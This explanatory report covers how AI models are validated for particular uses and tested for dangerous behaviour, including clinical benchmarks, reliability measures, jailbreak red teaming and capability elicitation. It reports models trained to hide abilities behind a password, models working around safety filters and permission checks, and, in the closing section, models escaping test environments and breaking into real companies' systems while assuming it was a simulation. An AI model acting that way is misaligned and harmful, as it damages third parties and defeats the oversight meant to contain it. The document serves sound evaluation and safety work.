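Developers could also try to make failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that a fixed extrapolation method works better on their highest risk scores. Developers would need an independent check that such training had changed the model's failures and not just the scores.

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Forecasts from real traffic partly address this, but Eshra and colleagues note that these forecasts also lose precision when a failure is rare enough. Attackers also change their queries when the old ones stop working, so a power law fitted to last month's attempts may not describe later ones.

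## How is a model validated for one particular use?

A company that builds a single product on a foundation model has an easier testing problem than the model's developer. The product has a defined task, and the company can find out who its users are and often collect real cases. This makes it feasible to meet several of the conditions for a trustworthy held-out score.

### Who can test what

A developer can search its training data for test items, examine the model's internal activity and run safety tests before release. But it doesn't know that a pharmacy chain will connect the model to a stock database and instruct it never to sell prescription drugs. The chain knows this and the harm a wrong dose could do, but it usually can't inspect the training data or the model's internal activity. So the developer has to test the general model, and the chain has to test the whole system on its own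 task, with the instructions, database, filters and interface in place.

The rest of a system can affect its performance nearly as much as the choice of model. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on the rules that Australian clinicians must follow, first without and then with the text of the relevant rule. Adding the rule changed a model's score by up to 36 points. Without it, the best and worst models were 41 points apart. Epstein, a general practitioner, adds that clinics rarely learn which model their software runs on, so they can't look up the developer's tests.

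### The use, the failures and their costs

Validating a model for one use starts with a written description of that use. Xian and colleagues wrote a sample specification for a chatbot that helps customers request over-the-counter medicines. It covers conversations of up to 12 turns, dosage limits, drug interactions, patients who leave out part of their history, and questions about drugs that don't exist. It also lists requests the chatbot should refuse, such as one for a prescription drug. Testers can turn each line into a few measurable tests, and anything missing from the specification counts as untested.

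The builder then lists the ways the system can fail and estimates how much harm each would do. If the chatbot wrongly says that a cough syrup is out of stock, the pharmacy loses a sale. If it misses an interaction with a blood thinner, a customer may die. An accuracy score gives both mistakes the same weight.

Epstein separates confident errors from cases where a model says it doesn't know, because a product can pass those cases to a person. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 54.7%, but their rates of confident error were almost the same, at 25.0% and 24.8%. Haiku declined to answer a fifth of the questions. (Epstein ran Haiku through a different service with some settings unrecorded, which may explain part of this.) Suppose that passing a question to a pharmacist costs $5 and a confident error costs $100 on average. Per 100 questions, referrals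 and errors would then cost about $2,511 with Opus and $2,582 with Haiku, a 3% difference despite the 18-point gap in accuracy.

Some failures should block a release however good the average score is. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) presents a scoring formula in which a critical safety failure caps the total below the level needed for approval. Bousetouane is affiliated with a company whose testing software uses the formula, but a builder can apply the principle without the software.

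### Realistic cases and a pass mark

The best test cases usually come from the work as people do it now. The pharmacy chain could draw a random sample of last year's questions to its staff and have two pharmacists answer each one independently. It should add rare but dangerous cases and score them separately, since mixing them in would distort the estimate of the everyday error rate.

Epstein wrote AusClinBench's 142 questions from public rules rather than from such a sample. The questions therefore favour rules that are precise, easy to check and easy to get wrong, and 37% of the questions are about billing. A score of 90% doesn't mean that a model would be wrong about one clinical question in ten.

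The pass mark should come before the results, because people who have seen a score can nearly always find a reason why it is good enough, or why it isn't. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a report for the US Department of Energy, ties approval to criteria that a programme declares in advance for a specific task and range of conditions. Epstein followed this practice at first. The plan for AusClinBench, dated 10 July 2026, set a threshold of 90% before any model had run. It also set out what to conclude from the 95% confidence interval around the leading model's score:

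- If the whole interval is below the threshold, models measurably fail.
- If the whole interval is above it, models clear the bar.
- If the interval crosses it, the test is undecided and needs more questions.

This is better than comparing the score itself with the threshold, because a single question can't then turn a fail into a pass.

### How AusClinBench turned out

Each question describes a short clinical situation and has one verifiable answer, and a program checks the model's answer against the key. Epstein published 30 questions and held out the other 112. In July, the leading model's whole interval was below 90%, so the verdict was that models fail. By October, after Epstein had added newer models and repaired some questions, GPT-6 Astra Pro led with 127 of 137 correct, or 92.7%. The other five questions, on which the guidelines give no directive, are scored separately. The model's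 interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes 90%, so the verdict was now undecided.

On 7 September, after the results were in, Epstein raised the threshold to 95%, arguing that an error rate of one in ten is too high for decisions about subsidies, bills and vaccines. The interval also includes 95%, so the change did not affect the verdict. Epstein discloses the change, and also that a "fail" would continue the project and that the higher threshold made a "fail" easier to reach.

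With more questions, the change in threshold could have decided the outcome. Epstein calculates that if the leading model kept scoring 92.7%, its whole interval would fall below 95% with about 350 questions. By the same formula, the interval would be wholly above 90% with about 475. On a test of 500 questions, a model with that score would therefore pass under July's 90% threshold and fail under September's 95% threshold.

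The verdict also depends on the answer key, which one doctor wrote and which has not yet been independently reviewed. For a question about how long a teenager should receive preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever, the key was based on a 2017 article, although the national guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer, and the program marked them wrong. Correcting the key moved each model's score by only 0.7 points. But if the key also turned out to be wrong for two answers that the top-scoring model was given credit for, that model's interval would drop below 95% and the verdict would become "fail".

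Some apparent failures came from the scoring. The scoring program had rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key read "entire_limb". Epstein converted eleven questions of this kind to multiple choice. On the nine he converted last, the number of answers that were wrong even with the rule supplied fell from 107 to 16. Choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer, so mismatched wording doesn't account for all of the fall.

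Testing a model with and without the rule also helps a builder decide what to fix. Of 791 failures, 684 (86%) disappeared when the model could read the rule. A company with these results should probably spend money on looking up current rules before paying for a stronger model. In an earlier experiment with ten models, web search raised every model's accuracy, to between 84% and 95%. In the test with the rule, however, Epstein supplied exactly the right clause, whereas a real product may find an outdated one or none. Only a test of the finished product can measure how often that happens.

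Epstein proposes that regulators treat the model as an ingredient. Australia's medicines regulator already keeps a list of permitted ingredients for some medicines, and it could similarly require models to meet a minimum accuracy and a maximum rate of confident errors on questions about local rules. Builders would still have to test their products, because a permitted model wouldn't guarantee a safe product, just as a permitted ingredient doesn't guarantee a safe medicine. Epstein says the standard would need independently reviewed answer keys and thresholds set before anyone knows the results.

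### Variations and subgroups

A system that answers a question correctly may fail when the same question contains a typing error. Researchers usually test for this by changing a limited number of characters in a text, or altering an image by a limited mathematical distance, and searching for a change that causes a failure. Xian and colleagues object that many such changes would never occur in practice, so they prefer realistic ones, such as a misspelt drug name in a patient record.

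Their second sample specification, for a system that drafts reports on MRI scans, covers images from the four leading scanner manufacturers, cropped images, comparisons of up to five images and requests about images that aren't MRI scans. The system may decline if the image quality is too poor. The team also suggests testing whether a model detects that information is missing, for example by giving it a chest X-ray and asking about a knee injury.

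Tests of this kind are uncommon. In the team's survey of biomedical models, only 5.9% were tested on data that had shifted from the original source and 3.9% on synthetic data. The two specifications are illustrations, and no one has yet shown that products tested this way fail less often.

Testers should also compare how well the system serves different groups of people. Twenty of Epstein's questions concern the care of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients, for whom many Australian rules differ. Models scored 79.5% on these and 69.8% on the rest, but these questions came mostly from easier subjects. Within the same subject, models scored 4.7 points higher on them, with an interval from −7.5 to +15.2, so models could be better or worse at these questions than at the rest.

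Results on individual questions were more informative than the group average. All 28 models gave the wrong answer about a vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule. On a question about ear infections in children, eight models gave an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance. Because of mistakes like these, a patient could miss out on a funded vaccine or a child could get the wrong dose. A builder can look for such mistakes by asking the same question about two patients who differ only in the relevant characteristic, then checking each answer against the rule for that patient.

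### Consistency over repeated runs

Two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one booking assistant always succeeds at eight kinds of request and always fails at two, while another succeeds 80% of the time at every kind. Both average 80%, but the company can have its staff handle the two kinds of request that the first assistant fails at. This wouldn't work for the second assistant, because any request may fail. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument for repeated testing, since running each task only once can't distinguish the two assistants.

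Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn the difference into a number. They run each of $T$ tasks several times, and score how far the results on each task agree. If $s_t$ is the share of runs on task $t$ that succeed, their measure is equivalent to

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1 - 4\,s_t(1-s_t)\bigr].$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0. The first booking assistant scores 1. The second scores $1 - 4 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$ if there are enough runs to measure its success rates accurately. It has a 33% chance of getting the same request right five times in a row. With few runs, the score is too high on average. For example, a task with a 50% chance of success averages 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

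The measure is designed to count consistent failure the same as consistent success, so an assistant that fails at everything also scores 1. Builders need to read it alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a model's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (here, how often the system breaks its operating rules and how serious the consequences are). They tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and deliberately made some tools fail.

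Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the period. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Even the best models often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models worked well despite broken tools, but several failed when the team merely rephrased the request.

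The results for confidence were mixed. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But a model that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. That requires higher confidence on successes than on failures, and models had not noticeably improved at this on GAIA.

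The study covers two benchmarks, each with one scaffold, and newer models have come out since the latest ones it tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The overall score also depends on how the team chose to weight its parts. The team left safety out of the score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. A builder can avoid the weighting problem by setting a separate minimum for each measure that matters to the product.

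Those minimums should depend on whether a person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Comparison with current practice, and a supervised trial

An error rate is hard to judge without knowing how well people do the same work with the tools they already use. Models averaged 56.0% on Epstein's questions about authority to prescribe subsidised medicines, but no clinicians took the test, so we don't know whether that is worse than current practice. Epstein says that prescribing software supplies most of these details, so the fair comparison is with a doctor who has that software. For that doctor, the main danger is an assistant that contradicts the software.

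If staff will review the system's answers, the builder should test staff and system together. Testing the system alone can't show whether a pharmacist who would have caught a drug interaction unaided will accept a confidently worded draft that misses it.

The last step is a supervised trial. For systems that control fusion experiments or power grids, the National Academies recommend testing the model first with a simulator, then with the real control equipment in a laboratory, and finally in shadow mode, where it receives live data and operators record its outputs without acting on them. A pharmacy could use shadow mode by having the chatbot draft answers to real questions while staff continue to write the ones customers see.

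Shadow mode provides the realistic cases that were hard to collect earlier, but often only a small number of them. By the rule of three, 1,000 conversations without a serious error are still consistent with a serious error rate of up to about 0.3%. Customers also don't see the drafts, so the trial can't show how they would respond to them. A limited release with close review can begin to show this.

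A project can continue after a poor validation result. The National Academies suggest limiting the model to the conditions where the evidence is good enough, or to an advisory role, until it meets the criteria for broader use.

### When fine-tuning weakens safeguards

All of this evidence applies only to the system as tested. Builders often fine-tune a model to improve it at their task, and this can undo some of the developer's safety work even when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues first showed this in 2023, when models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions gave more harmful responses than the originals.

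Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, checked how dependable the finding is. They gave 440 unsafe requests to two small open models and 150 fine-tuned versions of them, and measured the share that each fulfilled. Fine-tuning on either of two standard question-and-answer datasets raised that share substantially for both models. Fine-tuning one of the models on its own answers to the same questions led to a much lower share, which suggests that new content in the training data causes most of the increase. Versions of one model that differed only in their random seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, so a builder who tests one version and releases another can't assume that both would get the same result.

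The effect of fine-tuning on safety can be much larger or smaller in medicine. According to *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a measure of unsafe responses to high-risk medical questions was 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 61.2 for UltraMedical, a medical version of the same model, but only 4.8 for another medical version. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Several families of medical models became less safe, but UltraMedical consistently improved.

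So UltraMedical is the clearest example of lost safeguards on one test and the encouraging exception on the other. Both results are possible because the tests cover different situations and may have used different versions of the model. Somebody else's safety score for a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about a new use. The builder has to repeat the safety tests on the final version, checking for the failures listed for that product.

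Many organisations don't do the fine-tuning themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a supply-chain risk in which organisations download fine-tuned models from public collections and reuse them without repeating the original safety work. A company may then believe its model is well tested when all the tests were done on the original model, before fine-tuning.

### When the supplier changes the model

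A product can also break when its builder changes nothing, because most builders rent access to a model that the supplier may update or retire. The new version will often be better on average, but it may change particular behaviours the product depends on. In AusClinBench, two replies from Claude Sonnet 5.5 contained a complete answer followed by a corrected one. A person would have welcomed the correction, but the scoring program could read only a single answer, so it failed on both replies.

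Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which are stored cases that the system must still pass after every change. Suppose the old model gets 920 of 1,000 stored cases right and the new one gets 940. The new model may have fixed 50 cases and broken 30. If the 30 include most of the questions about children's doses, the pharmacy should not switch, even though accuracy rose by 2 points. The team should read every newly failed case and run each case several times, so that it doesn't mistake variation between runs for a difference between the models.

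Consistency must be compared separately from accuracy, since a more accurate successor can be less consistent. The builder can usually delay an update by requesting a fixed version of the model, but only for as long as the supplier offers it. The stored cases also need updating, as the rheumatic fever question shows, because a model that follows the current rule would fail a regression test with an outdated answer key.

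For dangerous equipment, the National Academies recommend that a system qualify again after any change to the data, model, controller or operating conditions. A small company can't afford a full trial after every edit to its instructions, but it could run the stored cases each time and repeat the supervised trial only when the model or the permitted uses change.

### What bank regulators ask for

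Banks were validating models long before foundation models existed. US guidance from 2011 set out how they should manage the risk of errors in models, such as those for credit scoring. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other regulators replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as including a check that a model's design is conceptually sound and an analysis of its outcomes. But it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance is also not enforceable.

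American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI agents by themselves. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that examiners were nonetheless asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own set of examination questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

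In November the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, performance monitoring, supplier risk and independent challenge. It starts from a defined purpose and a list of permitted actions, much like a task check.

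The OCC advises classifying risk by the possible consequences, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight, more than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences may call for more independent validation and less autonomy.

The framework sets no pass mark and, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes, doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks. A bank that wants to use a general-purpose model must therefore choose its own tests and thresholds and be ready to defend them to an examiner. It will have to rely heavily on outcomes, because it can usually see only what goes into a rented model and what comes out. It can't inspect every variable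 and ask whether it belongs there, as it can with its own credit model.

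## How is a model tested for dangerous or harmful behaviour?

A safety tester wants to know the worst that a system could plausibly do. An average is little help with that, though it is mostly what a bank or a pharmacy chain needs to judge how well its system does the job. If one wording in 1,000 gets a harmful answer out of a chatbot, someone who sends a single request has a 99.9% chance of a harmless reply, but someone who wants the harmful answer and tries 3,000 unrelated wordings has a 95% chance of getting it. Attackers also learn from each failure, so testers often have to imitate a determined opponent, and the reliability of their results depends on how well they do it.

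A successful search for dangerous behaviour also provides much stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one. If a tester gets a model to produce a workable plan for serious harm, and can reproduce the result, the model almost certainly has that ability. Kaur calculates that if the procedure would wrongly report such a success 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100. An unsuccessful search for a rare output barely changes those odds.

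Developers also have different incentives when they test for dangerous capabilities. A developer wants a high score on a mathematics benchmark, but a low score is more convenient on a weapons test, and a careless test will produce one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was cautious about its own work for similar reasons. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) judged the science too new for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

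Take a model that might help somebody break into a hospital's computers. Testers can study that danger with four kinds of test:

- In a capability evaluation, they find out whether the model can carry out such an attack.
- In a propensity evaluation, they watch whether it attacks systems that nobody told it to attack.
- In red teaming of safeguards, they try to get help with an attack out of the finished product, despite its protections.
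- In a human uplift study, they compare how well people do a similar task with and without the model.

### What a model can do

Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same Anthropic model with different safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic released with them in September describes the company's two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists currently needed to develop new weapons.

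Testing either ability directly would be dangerous, so Anthropic used substitutes.

| Test | Result that Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening | All 5 criteria met for all 10 pathogens | All 5 met for 1 pathogen |

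Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities. It plans to drop the DNA test because the scoring program can pass designs that would not work biologically and reject approaches that might work. A smaller problem is that scores on the image questions shifted when Anthropic updated the software that runs them. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers differences of that size meaningless.

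For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on human judgement. Specialists worked with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic decided, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, partly because it lacked new ideas and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

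Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the same decision about the next version but asks what score would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic's handling of another test supports this complaint. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but developers should be just as ready to discount reassuring scores on such grounds.

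Outside evaluators provide a partial check. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic supplied some of the information behind these conclusions and could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

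### What a model tends to do

In a propensity evaluation, the tester puts the model in a situation where it could cause harm and lets it choose what to do. Anthropic built one in 2026 after several Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. It is a version of capture the flag, an exercise in which a player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve hidden text. In Anthropic's version, the only solution lay outside the systems the model was allowed to touch, so the model could either give up or break the rules. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%.

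A model that misbehaves 30% of the time in a situation designed to tempt it will not necessarily do so at that rate in ordinary use. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. The two figures cover different behaviours, but the more important difference is that the test always presents a temptation, while office work rarely does. To estimate a rate of harm from the test result, a tester would have to know how often such temptations occur in ordinary use.

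The 30% figure is also in doubt because the newer models correctly stated, before every harmful action, that their environment was a simulation. They might behave differently if they thought the target was real. This problem affects propensity tests in general.

Capability and propensity tests also need different versions of the model. A model that refuses to answer a virology question gets a low score even if it knows the answer, so Anthropic ran many of its weapons tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse. That version would be useless for measuring propensity, because no customer will use it.

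### Whether the safeguards hold

A model with a dangerous ability can still be acceptable to release if people can't use that ability. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block those that seem to involve dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Red teamers look for a jailbreak, a way to get past all these safeguards.

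AISI's experts probe models in two ways. In scenario-based probing, they work through the defined steps of a particular crime and see how far the model will help with each. In goal-based probing, they start from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explore from there. Both methods give a detailed picture of a few situations, but using experts is expensive, and AISI usually tests each scenario only once.

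Anthropic reported that internal and external testing found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same result for that model. Such a result does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and how much it shows depends on the testers' record of finding jailbreaks in weaker products.

Safeguards can also fail by blocking too much. A product that refuses every chemistry question prevents misuse but is useless to chemists, so testers also need to measure how often safeguards block harmless requests. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers wrongly block fewer of these than Fable 5's did at launch, but still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic accepted the extra refusals in exchange for a wider safety margin because the new model is more capable of carrying out attacks. By contrast, Opus 5.5, tested as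 an agent without the released product's additional safeguards, helped with legitimate and dual-use security work at the highest rate of the models Anthropic compared, but also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

The last result also shows why red teamers should attack the whole system. Mythos 5.1 by itself gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It handled these requests better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds standing safety instructions.

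### Whether people do better with the model

A model that scores well on virology questions may still be of little use to an untrained person who wants to cause harm. In an uplift study, researchers give one group access to a model and another group only existing tools, usually the internet. Both groups then attempt the same tasks, which are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Researchers therefore also need some evidence that success at the harmless tasks predicts success at the dangerous ones.

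*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices who had language models with novices who had the internet alone. They worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with internet access were also scored on four of the sets, and the novices with language models beat them on three.

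A harder test is whether a model helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together imitate a method of producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Across all the tasks, having a model multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.4 or so, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

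The two studies are compatible, because written instructions may help much more with a question on a screen than with keeping cells alive in a dish. The laboratory trial was also weak evidence about the whole workflow. Its two percentages represent only four and five successful participants, so the trial could easily have missed an effect even if a model had doubled a novice's chances. It also used models from summer 2025, which are now several generations old. An eight-week trial takes about as long as the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, so a full study of each new model before release is hardly feasible. AISI's answer is to use uplift studies to learn what level of ability is worrying, then watch for that level with cheaper automated tests.

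Developers have also tried shorter exercises. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to produce a research plan with the model's help. According to the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Nobody tested these opinions with a control group that worked without it. The graders were also unimpressed by the plans, and no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

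### Bringing out a model's best performance

In Zhang's study, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Testers can make the same mistake. If a poor prompt or a missing tool keeps a score below the danger threshold, the developer may release a model that a more skilful person can put to dangerous use.

Capability elicitation is the effort to prevent this. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The main levers are these:

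- Better prompts, for example ones that encourage the model to break a task into parts.
- More reasoning, more attempts or several copies of the model that criticise one another's work.
- Tools such as a command line or web access, and a better scaffold.
- A helpful-only version, which removes most refusals.
- Fine-tuning on the kind of task in the test.

Allowing a model more attempts can greatly change its result. A model that solves a hacking challenge 10% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts, and a 99.5% chance in 50. The chance of at least one success is a fair measure of the threat if the attacker can recognise a success, as with a break-in. It is a less fair measure for a laboratory protocol, because somebody with 50 versions and no expertise won't know which one works.

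Elicitation has been uneven across developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on AI risks, compared what eight developers had published about it for their 2025 models. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at its hacking challenges and Google DeepMind between 10 and 50. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions, tools and prompts revised after failures. The comparison lists nothing for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. They may have done unpublished work, but an outsider has no reason to trust a low score from them.

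Nobody has proved that elicitation is complete. AISI said in 2024 that it was still far from being able to claim that it could elicit as much from a model as a motivated attacker could. Testers can still collect evidence on several points.

Evaluators first need to check why the model failed. Transcripts may show that a tool crashed or that the model refused, and neither is much evidence of what it can do. Anthropic found that even its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, though the company believes this did not change its conclusions.

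Testers can also try their methods on a model that they know has a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* describes models trained to conceal an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Clever prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, while steering, which alters the model's internal activity, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the most resistant model, so a tester who had tried only prompting would have reported that this model couldn't program. The experiment shows which methods can miss a hidden ability, but not how often ordinary models hide abilities, because researchers trained these models to do so.

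Testers should match their effort to the attackers they are worried about. AISI varies its elicitation with the skill, knowledge and computing budget of different attackers. Prompts taken from real novices suit a threat from novices, while a hostile state could use fine-tuning and elaborate scaffolds. A tester who has matched the attacker's resources, and finds that further effort no longer raises the score on fresh items, has a reasonable case for stopping.

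Testing often stops because time runs out. In AISI's 2024 scheme, automated tests took a few days, and only worrying or surprising results led to more intensive work, up to several weeks of expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study. This saves effort, but testing can end too early if the automated tests fail to elicit what the model can do. *Declare and Justify* (2024) therefore proposes that developers state their assumptions, including that elicitation was adequate, and that regulators require development to stop if a developer can't justify them. It argues that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, so a strict version of the rule would stop a great deal of development.

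### When anyone can download the model

Anthropic runs its model on its own computers, so it can offer one model with two sets of safeguards and tighten them after a new jailbreak appears. A developer can't do either with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters, run the model without classifiers and fine-tune away its refusals. The developer also can't recall the copies. Red-team results for the original safeguards are therefore almost irrelevant to misuse by a capable attacker. The developer has to assess what the model could do with no safeguards, after someone has trained it to be dangerous.

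Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, calls this method "malicious fine-tuning". For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges as an agent. The resulting versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, they were at most slightly more capable in biology and did not substantially advance the state of the art. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

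The experiment is a much better test than asking the original model to misbehave, but both comparisons have weaknesses. If each new open model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the danger can increase greatly over a series of releases. The test also covered only the fine-tuning methods of 2025, and people will be able to use better methods on the released files later. An open model therefore needs to pass by a wider margin than a closed one.

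Comparisons with closed models also go out of date quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, from a Chinese series of models released with open weights, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cybersecurity. That is reassuring about Kimi K3 for now, but if the lag holds, an ability that only the best closed models have today will be available without safeguards in less than a year.

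### When the test does the damage

Removing safeguards to measure a model's full ability makes the test itself hazardous. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three break-ins, and in September the company disclosed a fourth that had occurred in January.

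In all four cases, the model was playing capture the flag in an environment built by the same outside partner. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and nobody had told it which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and took credentials and user data | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
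| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and continued |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

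Anthropic initially judged these to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. The models had been told they were offline, and arguably drew a reasonable conclusion. Anthropic also saw it as a hopeful sign that the newest model had stopped.

The second assessment was harsher. Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through its transcript and added clues that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to think it came from a real system. The company now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion let the task continue. The research model's restraint also looked less impressive, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic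 regards the incidents as serious, though it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real.

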